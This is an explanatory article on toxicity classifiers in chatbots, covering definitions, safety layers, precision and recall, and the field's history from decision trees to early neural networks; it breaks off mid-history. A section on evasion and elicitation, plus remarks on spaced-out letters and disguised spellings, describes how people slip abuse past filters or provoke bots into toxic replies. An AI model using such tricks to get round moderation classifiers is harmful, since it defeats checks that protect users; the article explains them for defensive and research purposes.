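# Toxicity classification in dialogue systems: from decision trees to transformers, and the problem of adversarial examples

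## What a toxicity classifier does in a chatbot and how it is scored

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text is rude, abusive or hateful. Social networks and news sites use these classifiers to sort through comments, and chatbot developers use them to keep abuse out of conversations between people and machines. A chatbot, or dialogue system, is a program that converses with a person in turns. Each message is an utterance, and the utterances before it are its context. Classification methods have changed from decision trees in 1997 to large language models in 2026, but a classifier still takes in text and outputs a label or a number.

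Chatbots need such a filter because a model that imitates human conversations also picks up the toxic language in them, as Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) observed in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They also pointed out that a bot can be too cautious. If it answers every message by saying it doesn't know how to respond, it will offend nobody, but few people would want to talk to it.

### What counts as toxic

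An influential definition of toxicity comes from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and is closing at the end of 2026. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Go away, nobody asked you" fits that description even though it contains no swear words. The service also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, since a message can be one of these without being the others.

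Profanity is the use of swear words, which need not insult anyone, as in "Damn, I missed the bus". Offensive language is a much broader term that covers most rudeness, such as "You're an idiot". Abusive language overlaps with it heavily, but *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that abuse has a strong element of intention. Hate speech is narrower because it attacks people for belonging to a group, as in "People of that religion are all liars". The same review separates hate speech from personal attacks, which need not involve the victim's identity, and from cyberbullying, which is repeated over time against someone who cannot fight back. A classifier that receives one message at a time cannot distinguish a stranger's single "You're an idiot", which is a personal attack, from the same message sent every evening by a classmate, which may be cyberbullying.

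The borders between categories depend partly on policy. OpenAI's guide to its moderation service classifies hatred of people for their race, religion or disability as "hate", and hatred of chess players as "harassment".

Researchers also disagree about how broad a category toxicity is. The annotation guidelines for the MuTox dataset, which *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reprints, include profanity and pornographic language alongside hate speech and bullying, though a news report that describes violence does not count as bullying. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) covers hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment. Khapre, Mersha and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity in Online Platforms and AI Systems*, use a much broader definition, treating toxicity and harm as synonyms and including misinformation and fake news. After reviewing 140 publications,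 Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, concluded that the field has no common definition. A classifier's score on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to its performance on another unless the two define toxicity in similar ways.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that no text is toxic in itself. On their account, toxicity arises when an audience perceives a message as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. In their example, a profane message in Chinese causes no stress to someone who reads no Chinese, and so registers as low in toxicity. The argument explains why annotators disagree even about "I don't like you", and why a slur can be an insult from one speaker and a sign of solidarity from another. It is harder to apply in a chatbot, because the filter has to act before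 the user has read the reply and so cannot measure the user's reaction. Berezin and colleagues concede that the audience, its norms and its stress may all be unknown at that moment. They still see a use for ordinary text classifiers, as estimates of how far a message would break the norms of an assumed audience.

### Where the classifier sits

A chatbot's developers can apply a classifier to the user's message, the bot's reply and the text from which the bot learns. Xu and colleagues call the arrangement around a finished bot a safety layer. The classifier first checks the user's message. If the message passes, the bot composes a reply, which the classifier also checks. If either fails, the user gets a prepared response instead. In their experiments, this was either a polite, non-committal sentence or an offer to switch to a topic drawn at random from 1,087 safe ones. The prepared response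 becomes part of the conversation's history, so the bot can carry on from it. The safety layer depends on an accurate classifier, because false alarms derail the conversation and misses let abuse through.

The user's messages and the bot's replies need different treatment. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023) note in *Recent Advances towards Safe, Responsible, and Moral Dialogue Systems* that users may write anything, and that the system has to respond suitably to all of it. Someone who writes "My boss called me an idiot" is looking for sympathy, so a filter should not end the conversation because of the word "idiot". The bot, however, should not call the user an idiot.

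Commercial services similarly check both the user's prompt and the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, its Azure service runs both through a set of classifiers and by default blocks hateful text in either one if it exceeds a "medium" level of severity. OpenAI leaves more to the developer. Its service can return scores for the input and output with the generated text, but the model answers regardless of the scores, and the company advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy. One reason is that a polite refusal can itself trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful thing it refuses. The scores also arrive only after the reply is complete, so if an application displays it word by word, the user may already have read it.

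Filtering the training data happens long before any conversation. Xu and colleagues tried removing individual examples that triggered their classifier, and also tried removing everything by any author who triggered it with more than 12% of their posts. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual language model, reports that its developers built a classifier for each language and discarded the 5% of documents with the highest scores. This removes the same share from every language, regardless of how much abuse the documents contain. OpenAI also reports using safety classifiers to reduce harmful content in the training data of GPT-5.6, a 2026 model.

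However, a bot trained only on clean data may handle offensive language badly. Xu and colleagues point out that their models often copied the user's words, including insults. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small language model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse. The 4chan text made up at most a quarter of the total. Models trained on more of it were better at recognising toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text by default, but the researchers could suppress this more easily by adjusting the models' internal activity as they wrote. After this adjustment, models trained with a moderate share of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained with none. The result is a reason to doubt that more filtering is always better, but the models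 had only about a billion parameters, so it is not much of a guide to training large commercial models.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Most classifiers learn from labelled data, meaning messages that people have marked as toxic or harmless. Some projects use finer labels, such as "hateful", "offensive but not hateful" and "neither". The classifier turns each message into features, which are measured properties such as the words it contains, and learns which features go with which label.

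Developers divide the labelled messages into three sets. They train the classifier on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final measurement. Xu and colleagues, for instance, divided one collection of conversations into 69,274 utterances for training, 7,002 for validation and 2,598 for testing. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine-learning course, recommends a test set that resembles real use and shares no examples with the training set. It also cautions that test sets "wear out" when developers keep adjusting a classifier to do well on the same messages, so that its results on them no longer predict how it will do on new ones.

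The classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, the score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. It does not measure severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher than a vicious remark in veiled language, because readers are more likely to agree that the insult is toxic.

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system treats a message as toxic. A plug-in from the Coral Project, which makes commenting software for news sites, by default rejects comments that score above 0.8 on Perspective. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for cleaning training data, uses two thresholds. It accepts text that scores below 0.1, rejects text that scores above 0.5, and can send anything in between to a language model for a second opinion, so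 the language model doesn't have to run on easy cases. These thresholds don't carry over to another classifier, or even to a later version of the same one. OpenAI tells developers that they may have to recalibrate their thresholds when it upgrades the underlying model.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives, the harmless messages that the system flags, and increases false negatives, the toxic messages that it misses. Lowering it does the reverse. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains that the obvious choice of 0.5 is often a poor one because one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other, and the kind of message the filter is meant to catch may be rare.

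### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 messages, of which 70 are toxic. Its filter flags 50 of the toxic messages and 30 harmless ones.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 900 | 920 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are toxic: 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Recall is the share of toxic messages that the filter flags: 50 out of 70, or 71.4%. F1 combines them through the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers when they are far apart:

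F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 66.7%

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were right, is 95%, much higher than the other figures. But a filter that flags nothing would reach 93%, because it would be right about the 930 harmless messages, and its recall would be zero. For this reason, Google's course advises against relying on accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other, which is called class imbalance. Toxicity researchers therefore often report F1 for the toxic class alone.

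F1 can also hide differences between filters. If the operator raises the threshold so that the filter catches only 40 toxic messages but flags just 10 harmless ones, precision rises to 80% and recall drops to 57.1%. F1 is still 66.7%, so it gives no basis for choosing between the two filters, even though a chatbot for children and a support line where people describe abuse they have suffered would probably need different ones.

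Precision also depends on how common toxic messages are. The filter in the table catches 71.4% of toxic messages and flags 3.2% of harmless ones. At those rates, its precision is about 94% if 400 of the 1,000 messages are toxic. If only 7 are toxic, precision falls to about 13.5%, and most of the messages it flags are harmless. Research datasets can have a mix like the first. In the collection of Xu and colleagues, 27,225 of the 69,274 training utterances were offensive, because the researchers had asked people to provoke the bot. Precision measured on such data can be much higher than the same filter would achieve in ordinary conversation.

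Some developers report results without choosing a threshold. They plot precision against recall at every possible threshold and give the area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.950 for sexual content on a public test set, 0.832 for harassment and 0.790 for hate, so a moderation model can be much more reliable in one category than in another.

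### Evasion and elicitation

All of these measurements assume that people write their messages without thinking about the filter, but some people do think about it. An adversarial example is an input that someone writes or alters to make a model get it wrong. Chatbots have two models to attack.

In evasion, an attacker tries to get a toxic message past the classifier by making it score below the threshold, so successful attacks lower recall. In elicitation, the attacker tries to make the chatbot produce a toxic reply. The attacker's own message may be harmless, and a filter that lets a harmless message through has made no mistake, even if the bot's reply is vile. Xu and colleagues draw this contrast between their own experiment, in which people tried to get offensive replies from a bot, and earlier work in which people tried to get offensive messages past a classifier. Both are forms of red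 teaming, which means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or a researcher to find its failures.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats "toxicity elicitation" and "safety failure" as two views of one problem, which makes sense for a language model on its own. With a safety layer around the model, they are separate problems, because an attacker who wants an abusive reply to reach the screen has to elicit it from the bot, and the reply then has to evade the classifier. Published tests often cover only one of these steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests whether adversarial prompts can draw harmful help from the model without the classifiers that surround it in normal use, so the results apply to the model and not to the complete product.

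## 1997 to 2018: decision trees and support vector machines on hand-built features

Developers of early toxicity classifiers chose features of a message that might matter, such as an insult close to the word "you", and wrote code to measure them. An algorithm then learned from labelled examples how to combine the measurements. *Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) used this method to sort email into harmless messages and "flames", a common word at the time for abusive messages.

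Spertus collected 1,222 messages that visitors had sent through feedback forms on political websites, including NewtWatch, which criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, and The Right Side of the Web, a conservative site. Searching for swear words would have been a poor way to find flames in these messages, because only 12% of the flames contained vulgarities and more than a third of the vulgar messages were not flames. For example, some people swore about Gingrich in messages to NewtWatch, whose owners were unlikely to be offended.

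Two men and two women rated each message as "flame", "maybe" or "okay". Spertus told them not to count as abuse disagreement alone or insults about someone the sender and recipient both disliked. All four agreed on 80% of the messages. She treated a message as a flame if at least three raters called it one, and 7.5% of the messages met this threshold.

### Smokey's 47 features

Smokey first put each message into a standard format with one sentence per line. A parser then worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence, and Smokey ran Spertus's hand-written rules on the result. Each rule returned 1 if it applied to the sentence and 0 if it didn't, except for one that counted exclamation marks. Smokey added up the results for all the sentences, which gave 47 numbers for the whole message. If the parser read it correctly, "You idiots! Get a life!" would score 2 for exclamation marks and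 1 each for "you" followed by a noun phrase, a negative word near "you", a short command and a stock insult. The other 42 numbers would be zero.

Many of the rules concerned how the sender used a word. Of the sentences with a negative word such as "idiot" or "lousy" near "you", 74% came from flames, compared with 20% when the word had no obvious target. All four sentences that combined an obscenity with the name of one of the site's "villains" came from harmless messages, while 59% of the 17 other obscene sentences came from flames. These counts are small, but they explain why a list of bad words did so poorly.

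Grammatical cues were less reliable. Spertus had noticed that commands tend to be insulting, as in "Get lost!", and 14% of short commands came from flames, about twice the overall rate. The figure might have been higher if the parser had not misread "Cool page" as a command.

Other rules detected thanks, praise and offers to link to the site. Some used lists that Spertus wrote for each site, because "Slick Willy", a nickname for Bill Clinton, was probably an insult when sent to NewtWatch but not when sent to conservatives. The lists gave Smokey a little information about who would read the message, but it had none about any earlier correspondence.

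### How a decision tree chooses its tests

To turn the 47 numbers into a decision, Spertus used C4.5, a program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, each on one feature, that ends in a label. C4.5 extends ID3, an earlier program that Quinlan described in *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986).

Suppose there are eight training messages, four of them flames. C4.5 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy:

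entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of flames. Entropy is 1 for an even mixture and 0 when every message has the same label. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

Three of the eight messages have an insult near "you", and all three are flames. The other five are one flame and four harmless messages, with an entropy of 0.722. The gain is therefore 1 − (3/8 × 0 + 5/8 × 0.722) = 0.549. The table compares this test with two others.

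| Test | Groups after the split | Information gain | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult near "you"? | 3 flames; 1 flame and 4 harmless | 0.549 | 0.575 |
| Swear word? | 2 flames and 1 harmless; 2 flames and 3 harmless | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Which sender? | 8 groups of one message | 1.000 | 0.333 |

The sender has the highest gain because each message comes from a different person, so every group is pure. But this test is useless for a message from anyone new. C4.5 corrects for this by dividing the gain by the split information, which is the entropy of the group sizes. This entropy is 3 for eight groups of one and 0.954 for groups of three and five. C4.5 then picks the test with the highest gain ratio among those with at least average gain (0.533 here), which is the test for an insult near "you". It repeats the procedure within each group that is still mixed, then cuts back branches that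 seem to fit accidents of the training data.

Spertus had 720 training messages, in which harmless ones outnumbered flames by almost ten to one. Tree generators do badly on such lopsided data, so she first removed every message that matched any of ten rules for recognizing friendly messages. One rule matched the phrase "keep up the good work", which appeared in 70 training messages, only one of which was a flame. The filtering reduced the ratio to 4.5 to one but also removed ten of the 58 flames. Since Smokey treated every removed message as harmless, a perfect tree could have caught only 48 of the 58, or 83%.

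C4.5 learned a short list of rules from the remaining messages. One labels a message a flame if it insults the recipient and contains at most one short command. Another requires an obscenity, no villain and no short commands. It's hard to see why an extra command would make an insult less hostile, and C4.5 had only 48 flames to learn from, so some of these conditions may be due to chance.

### What Smokey caught and missed

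Spertus tested the finished program on 502 new messages. She left out those on which the raters had disagreed, which probably made the test easier. These are the results for the remaining 460:

| | Flame | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 422 | 432 |
| Total | 28 | 432 | 460 |

Smokey caught 18 of the 28 flames, a recall of 64.3%. Precision was also 64.3%, because it missed 10 flames and wrongly flagged 10 harmless messages. Accuracy was 95.7%, but a program that never flagged anything would have reached 93.9%. With so few flames in the test, the recall figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 79%.

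C4.5 could also output "maybe", which Spertus counted as a flame. Counting only definite flames would have lowered recall to 36% and raised precision to 71%.

She also tried linear regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. It recognised 97% of the harmless messages but only 39% of the flames. It had done much better on messages held back from the original 720. Spertus suspected the difference arose because she had adjusted the features by hand to suit those 720 messages, adding any insulting adjective her rules had missed. Hand-built features can therefore overfit, or suit the training examples too closely, before any algorithm starts learning.

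One flame got through because its author had written "G E T O V E R I T", with spaces between the letters. Others used friendly phrases sarcastically, including one that began "Keep up your efforts" and went on to call those efforts "benign and pointless". Spertus predicted an "arms race" in which flamers would learn to get around published rules. She still expected filters to be worthwhile, because most flamers would know little about them, especially if people customised their own. Altered spelling later became a standard way to attack much more sophisticated classifiers.

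### Counting words instead of writing rules

Smokey's rules took a lot of work, and they covered only the insults that Spertus had thought of. Making every word a feature takes less work. A bag-of-words model does this by counting how often each word appears in a message and ignoring the order. It therefore represents "You are not an idiot, he is" and "He is not an idiot, you are" identically, although only the second insults the recipient.

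N-grams preserve some of the word order. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "you are not" contains the bigrams (two-word n-grams) "you are" and "are not". The two sentences about the idiot differ in their bigrams, since only one contains "idiot you". However, using n-grams greatly increases the number of features. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible bigrams, most of which never appear in the training data.

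Raw counts also give a lot of influence to words that appear everywhere. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this. In its basic form, the weight of a word in a message is:

weight = count in the message × log (number of messages / number of messages that contain the word)

If "you" appears in 500 of 1,000 messages and "idiot" in 10, each "you" gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69, and each "idiot" gets log 100, or 4.61. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026) describes TF-IDF as emphasising the words that help to tell messages apart, but the formula does not use the labels. A rare harmless word such as "trombone" would get the same weight as an equally rare insult, and "you" gets a low weight even though Spertus found it useful next to an insult. The classifier has to learn from the labels which heavily weighted words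 matter.

Razavi, Inkpen and colleagues (2010), in *Offensive Language Detection Using Multi-level Classification*, combined word counts with a hand-written dictionary of about 2,700 insulting words and phrases, which they graded from 1 to 5. They used 1,153 messages from Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, and 372 sentences that people had typed into a company's chatbot-like service to ask for information or entertainment.

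Their system had three levels. The first reduced 15,636 features to about 1,700 using naive Bayes, which estimates how likely each word is in each class and multiplies the probabilities as if the words were independent. The second used another version of naive Bayes to estimate the probability that the message was a flame. The third made the final decision based on this estimate and the number and grade of dictionary entries in the message.

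Accuracy on held-out messages rose from 81% after the first level to 91% after the second and 97% after the third. The complete system caught 32 of 36 flames and flagged none of 86 harmless messages. Almost a third of the messages in this collection were flames, so although these results look far better than Smokey's, they come from a different task. Razavi and colleagues note that human judges of the Usenet messages agreed with one another only 92% of the time. They take the system's closer match with the labels as evidence that it adapts well to a particular use. It could also mean that the system had learned the habits of particular annotators, or that the small test set was easy.

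### Support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) was another common way to learn from word counts. A linear SVM multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b to get a score. It classifies the text as toxic if the score is above zero and harmless if it is below zero.

Many sets of weights may separate the training messages correctly. An SVM uses one that leaves a wide gap, or margin, between the two classes. The wide margin is meant to keep a new message on the correct side even if it differs slightly from the training messages. The margin is the region between scores of −1 and +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so small weights give a wide margin.

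Messages that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of it incur a penalty called the hinge loss. If y is +1 for a toxic message and −1 for a harmless one, then:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

Training adjusts the weights w to minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (total hinge loss). The developer chooses C, which sets how much errors matter relative to a wide margin.

For example, a classifier could have only three features, the counts of "idiot", "you" and "thanks". Weights A are 1.5 for "idiot", 0.5 for "you" and −2 for "thanks", with b = −1. Weights B are 2 for all three words, with b = −3.

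| Message | Label | Score with A | Loss with A | Score with B | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You idiot | toxic | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| See you tomorrow | harmless | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| My boss called me an idiot | harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Thanks, idiot | toxic | −1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Weights B classify all four messages correctly. Weights A misclassify the last two, although they look sensible because "idiot" counts towards toxicity and "thanks" counts against it. The quantity the SVM minimises is 3.25 + 4.5C for A and 6 for B, so it is lower for B if C is above about 0.61.

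But B succeeds only because it counts "thanks" as a sign of hostility, so it also gives "Thanks, you too" a score of +1 and flags it. Each word adds the same amount wherever it appears, so the model cannot learn that "thanks" is friendly before "you too" and sarcastic before "idiot" unless someone adds a feature for the combination.

Yin and colleagues (2009) made an early attempt to use conversational context. They trained a classifier to find harassment in chat rooms and forums, using features of a post's words and sentiment along with features that compared the post with its neighbours. They reasoned that a harassing post tends to stand out from the discussion around it. The comparison features measured how much a post differed from its neighbours, but contained very little of what the neighbours said. Their best F1 was 44%.

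### Hate speech as a separate target

*Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (2025) counts Warner and Hirschberg among the first researchers to train a classifier on labelled examples of hate speech. In *Detecting Hate Speech on the World Wide Web* (2012), they focused on anti-Semitism because they thought hatred of each group has its own vocabulary of stereotypes. Three annotators labelled 1,000 paragraphs, mostly from websites the American Jewish Congress had identified as offensive. An author then corrected labels that seemed inconsistent.

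They trained a linear SVM on several sets of features. The smallest set, 13 single words that pointed towards anti-Semitism, did best, with 68% precision, 60% recall and an F1 of 0.63. Its accuracy was 94%, compared with 91% for calling every paragraph harmless. The largest set had 3,537 features, including short sequences of words and parts of speech. Its F1 was only 0.47, likely because about 90 anti-Semitic paragraphs were too few to learn thousands of weights.

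"Television" was the strongest sign of anti-Semitism among the 13 words because the paragraphs contained many conspiracy theories about the media. It would be a poor sign almost anywhere else. The classifiers also flagged the harmless question "What do knowledgeable jews say?" because the training data contained too few neutral uses of "jews".

The labels mattered more than the features. When Warner and Hirschberg used the annotators' majority vote without one author's corrections, the recall of the 13-word classifier fell from 60% to 7%. Their claim that the best classifier matched human annotators, who also had an F1 of 0.63, therefore depends on that author's judgment of the correct labels.

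They also studied comments that Yahoo had removed from its discussion groups, and found many offensive words disguised with a changed letter, a sound-alike spelling or symbols between the letters. They considered the disguise itself a sign of offensiveness, since people have little reason to disguise inoffensive words.

Five years later, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to separate hate speech from language that was only offensive. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred of a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a list of words that internet users had identified as hateful. At least three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. Of the 24,802 tweets in the final dataset, only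 about 5% were hate speech by majority vote, while 76% were offensive but not hateful. As with the vulgarities in Spertus's email, searching for listed words turned up many messages that were not the target.

The researchers used TF-IDF weights for sequences of one to three words, and added features for grammar, sentiment, readability, hashtags and links. Linear SVMs and logistic regression did best among the several algorithms they compared. They chose logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum like a linear SVM but converts it into a probability.

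The model had an overall F1 of 0.90. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, which gives an F1 of about 0.51. The overall score was higher because most of the tweets were in the "offensive" class, on which the model did well.

The model labeled about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones as hate speech. In every 1,000 tweets, about 760 were offensive and 50 were hateful, so the model would correctly label about 31 hateful tweets and mislabel about 38 offensive ones as hate speech. More than half of the tweets it labeled as hate speech were therefore not hateful. It also misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech as offensive or innocuous. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because Davidson and colleagues trained the final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets.

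Many of the mistakes came from the model's reliance on particular words. It classed a tweet saying that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States as "neither", because the tweet contained no slur or swear word. It also classed a tweet in which a gay man praised a film for casting an openly queer actor in the lead as hateful or offensive. Human labels caused some of the apparent errors. Someone had labelled a complaint about the name of the Washington Redskins football team as hate speech, although the author was objecting to racism.

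### Sixty-two algorithms and a list of bad words

In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, Noever (2018) compared 62 algorithms from 19 families, including decision trees, SVMs and small neural networks. The data came from 159,571 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, released by Jigsaw. Noever measured 28 simple features, such as the number of capital letters, exclamation marks, first-person pronouns and words associated with anger, but used no n-grams.

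A count of words from a bad-word list was the most useful feature. Punctuation, capital letters and first-person pronouns also helped, while most of the emotional features contributed little. Spertus had found vulgarity a poor guide, perhaps because polite contempt is more common in letters to a political website than among the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw's raters marked as toxic.

The comparison of algorithms is much weaker evidence. To balance the seven classes, Noever cut each to the size of the rarest, which had 41 examples. A neural network that averaged several models put about 40% of comments in the correct class, compared with 14% for random guessing. Noever also left every algorithm on its default settings and excluded any that took more than a few hours. The resulting ranking is a poor guide to which algorithm would do best with a large training set.

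Changing the algorithm could not restore information that the features had left out. A bag-of-words model treats "idiot" and "imbecile" as no more related than "idiot" and "Tuesday", so it has to learn each insult separately and cannot recognise one that was absent from its training data. N-grams record only neighbouring words, so they cannot link an insult to a "not" that negates it from a dozen words away. Most of these systems also classified each message without its context. The reply "Yes, of course" had the same features whether the chatbot had asked "Should I tell everyone your secret?" or "Do all immigrants deserve to die?"

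*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* notes that these classical methods are still competitive in some settings, and their weights and rules are easy to inspect. Perspective, which already used a neural network in 2018, still depended on single words. That year, Noever submitted an apology in which Twitter's chief executive said that the company "sucked" at dealing with abuse, and Perspective gave it a toxicity score of 0.77. A version that said the company was "not good at" dealing with abuse, and promised to improve, scored 0.35.

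## 2015 to 2021: from word vectors to transformer classifiers

Word vectors let classifiers connect "idiot" with "imbecile". A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large amount of unlabelled text, adjusting them until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. If a classifier then learns from labelled messages that "idiot" is usually an insult, it can often recognise "imbecile" too, even if none of those messages contained it.

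A common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying each number in one vector by the number in the same position in the other and adding up the results. ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the vectors. With only two numbers per word, "idiot" might be (2, 0.3), "imbecile" (1.9, 0.2) and "Tuesday" (0.1, 1.8). The similarity of "idiot" to "imbecile" is then 0.999, and its similarity to "Tuesday" is 0.20.

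Words that appear in similar sentences tend to get similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Tweets* (Badjatiya, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) lists "male" as the closest word to "female" in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. "Love" and "hate" also appear in similar sentences, but a toxicity classifier needs to tell them apart.

### Averaging the vectors

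The simplest way to represent a whole message is to average the vectors of its words. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, did this in a program called fastText, which passes the average to a linear classifier:

probabilities = softmax(B × A × x)

In this formula, x lists each word's share of the message, A is the table of word vectors, and B contains the classifier's weights. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Training adjusts the word vectors as well as the weights, so the vectors adapt to the task.

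FastText took 10 seconds or less to make one pass through each dataset in the study on an ordinary processor, while a convolutional network that read the text character by character took between an hour and five days on a graphics processor. The two were about equally accurate at tasks such as telling good reviews from bad ones.

However, an average ignores word order, as a bag-of-words model does. Adding vectors for pairs of neighbouring words raised accuracy by 1 to 4% in the researchers' tests. Averaging also dilutes insults in longer messages, because one word accounts for a fifth of the average in a five-word message but only a fiftieth in a fifty-word one.

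### Convolutional and recurrent networks

A convolutional network applies filters to short stretches of text. Each filter is a set of weights that covers, for example, three consecutive word vectors. The network slides each filter along the message, computes a score at each position and usually keeps the highest. A filter that responds to "shut your mouth" therefore gives the same score wherever the phrase appears, and a long message does not dilute the score. But a single layer of three-word filters cannot connect "never" with "idiot" in "I would never, whatever my brother says, call you an idiot".

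Recurrent networks read the words in order and, after each word, update a list of numbers called the hidden state. The new state depends on the previous state and the current word, so in principle the state can still carry information about "never" when the network reaches "idiot". Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are recurrent networks with additional weights that control what stays in the state. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) are a simpler version. The influence of early words can still fade in a long comment. A bidirectional network reduces this problem by also reading the text backwards and combining the two results.

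Badjatiya and colleagues compared these designs on 16,000 tweets that people had labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Starting from GloVe vectors, the convolutional network had an F1 of 0.839, fastText 0.829 and the LSTM 0.808. An SVM with TF-IDF features reached 0.816, better than the LSTM and not far behind the other two. The scores varied by 0.01 to 0.025 between test runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

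Training also changed the word vectors. The neighbours of "pakistan" included Karachi and Lahore before training, and "murderer" and "terrorism" afterwards. The networks had learned from the labelled tweets that mentions of Pakistan tended to occur in racist messages. This association helps to classify similar tweets, but it could lead a classifier to flag someone talking about a holiday in Lahore.

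### A hundred thousand comments from Wikipedia

Neural networks have many more parameters to learn than Smokey's decision tree, so they needed more labelled messages. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) supplied 115,737 labelled comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another's work. At least ten people judged whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment.

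Annotators, by majority vote, labelled only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 Wikipedia comments as personal attacks. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of the block. Of these, 16.9% were attacks. This gave classifiers many more examples of attacks, but also made attacks about 13 times as common in the dataset as on Wikipedia.

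The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.45. Wulczyn and colleagues used this disagreement in training. If seven of ten raters called a comment an attack, the classifier's training target could be 0.7 instead of 1. Classifiers trained on these shares were better than those trained on rounded labels, even at predicting the majority's opinion.

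They also compared words with character n-grams, which are runs of consecutive letters or symbols. A classifier that uses whole words treats "idiot" and "idi0t" as different words, but both contain the n-gram "idi". With logistic regression and majority-vote labels, switching from words to characters raised the area under the ROC curve from 94.6% to 96.2%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. The best classifier was a small neural network trained on character n-grams and the share of raters who called each comment an attack. It predicted other people's judgments about as well as the combined answers of three raters did.

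In December 2017, Jigsaw released a larger collection of talk-page comments for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The competition attracted 4,551 teams, according to *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The dataset had six labels, and a comment could have several at once. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues counted 21,384 toxic comments among the 223,549 in the full dataset, but only 689 threats (*Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, 2018). Jigsaw published no official definitions of the six labels, though it explained what it meant by "toxic".

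Jigsaw was developing Perspective at the same time, in collaboration with Wikipedia, The New York Times, The Economist and the Guardian. Noever reported in 2018 that the service used a convolutional network and worked only in English. Each comment in its training data had at least ten human ratings on a scale from "Very toxic" to "Very healthy". The network was somewhat sensitive to neighbouring words. When Noever changed "suck" to "don't suck" and "never sucked" in the Twitter executive's apology, the score fell from 0.77 to 0.64.

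### What the neural networks got wrong

Van Aken and colleagues tested several kinds of network on the Kaggle data. They averaged the F1 scores of the individual labels, which gives the rare threats as much influence as the common insults. The best network, a bidirectional GRU with an added attention layer, an early form of the method that transformers rely on, scored 0.783. Logistic regression on character n-grams scored 0.776, the same as the convolutional network, so the more elaborate designs improved the score very little. Combining all the classifiers raised it only to 0.791.

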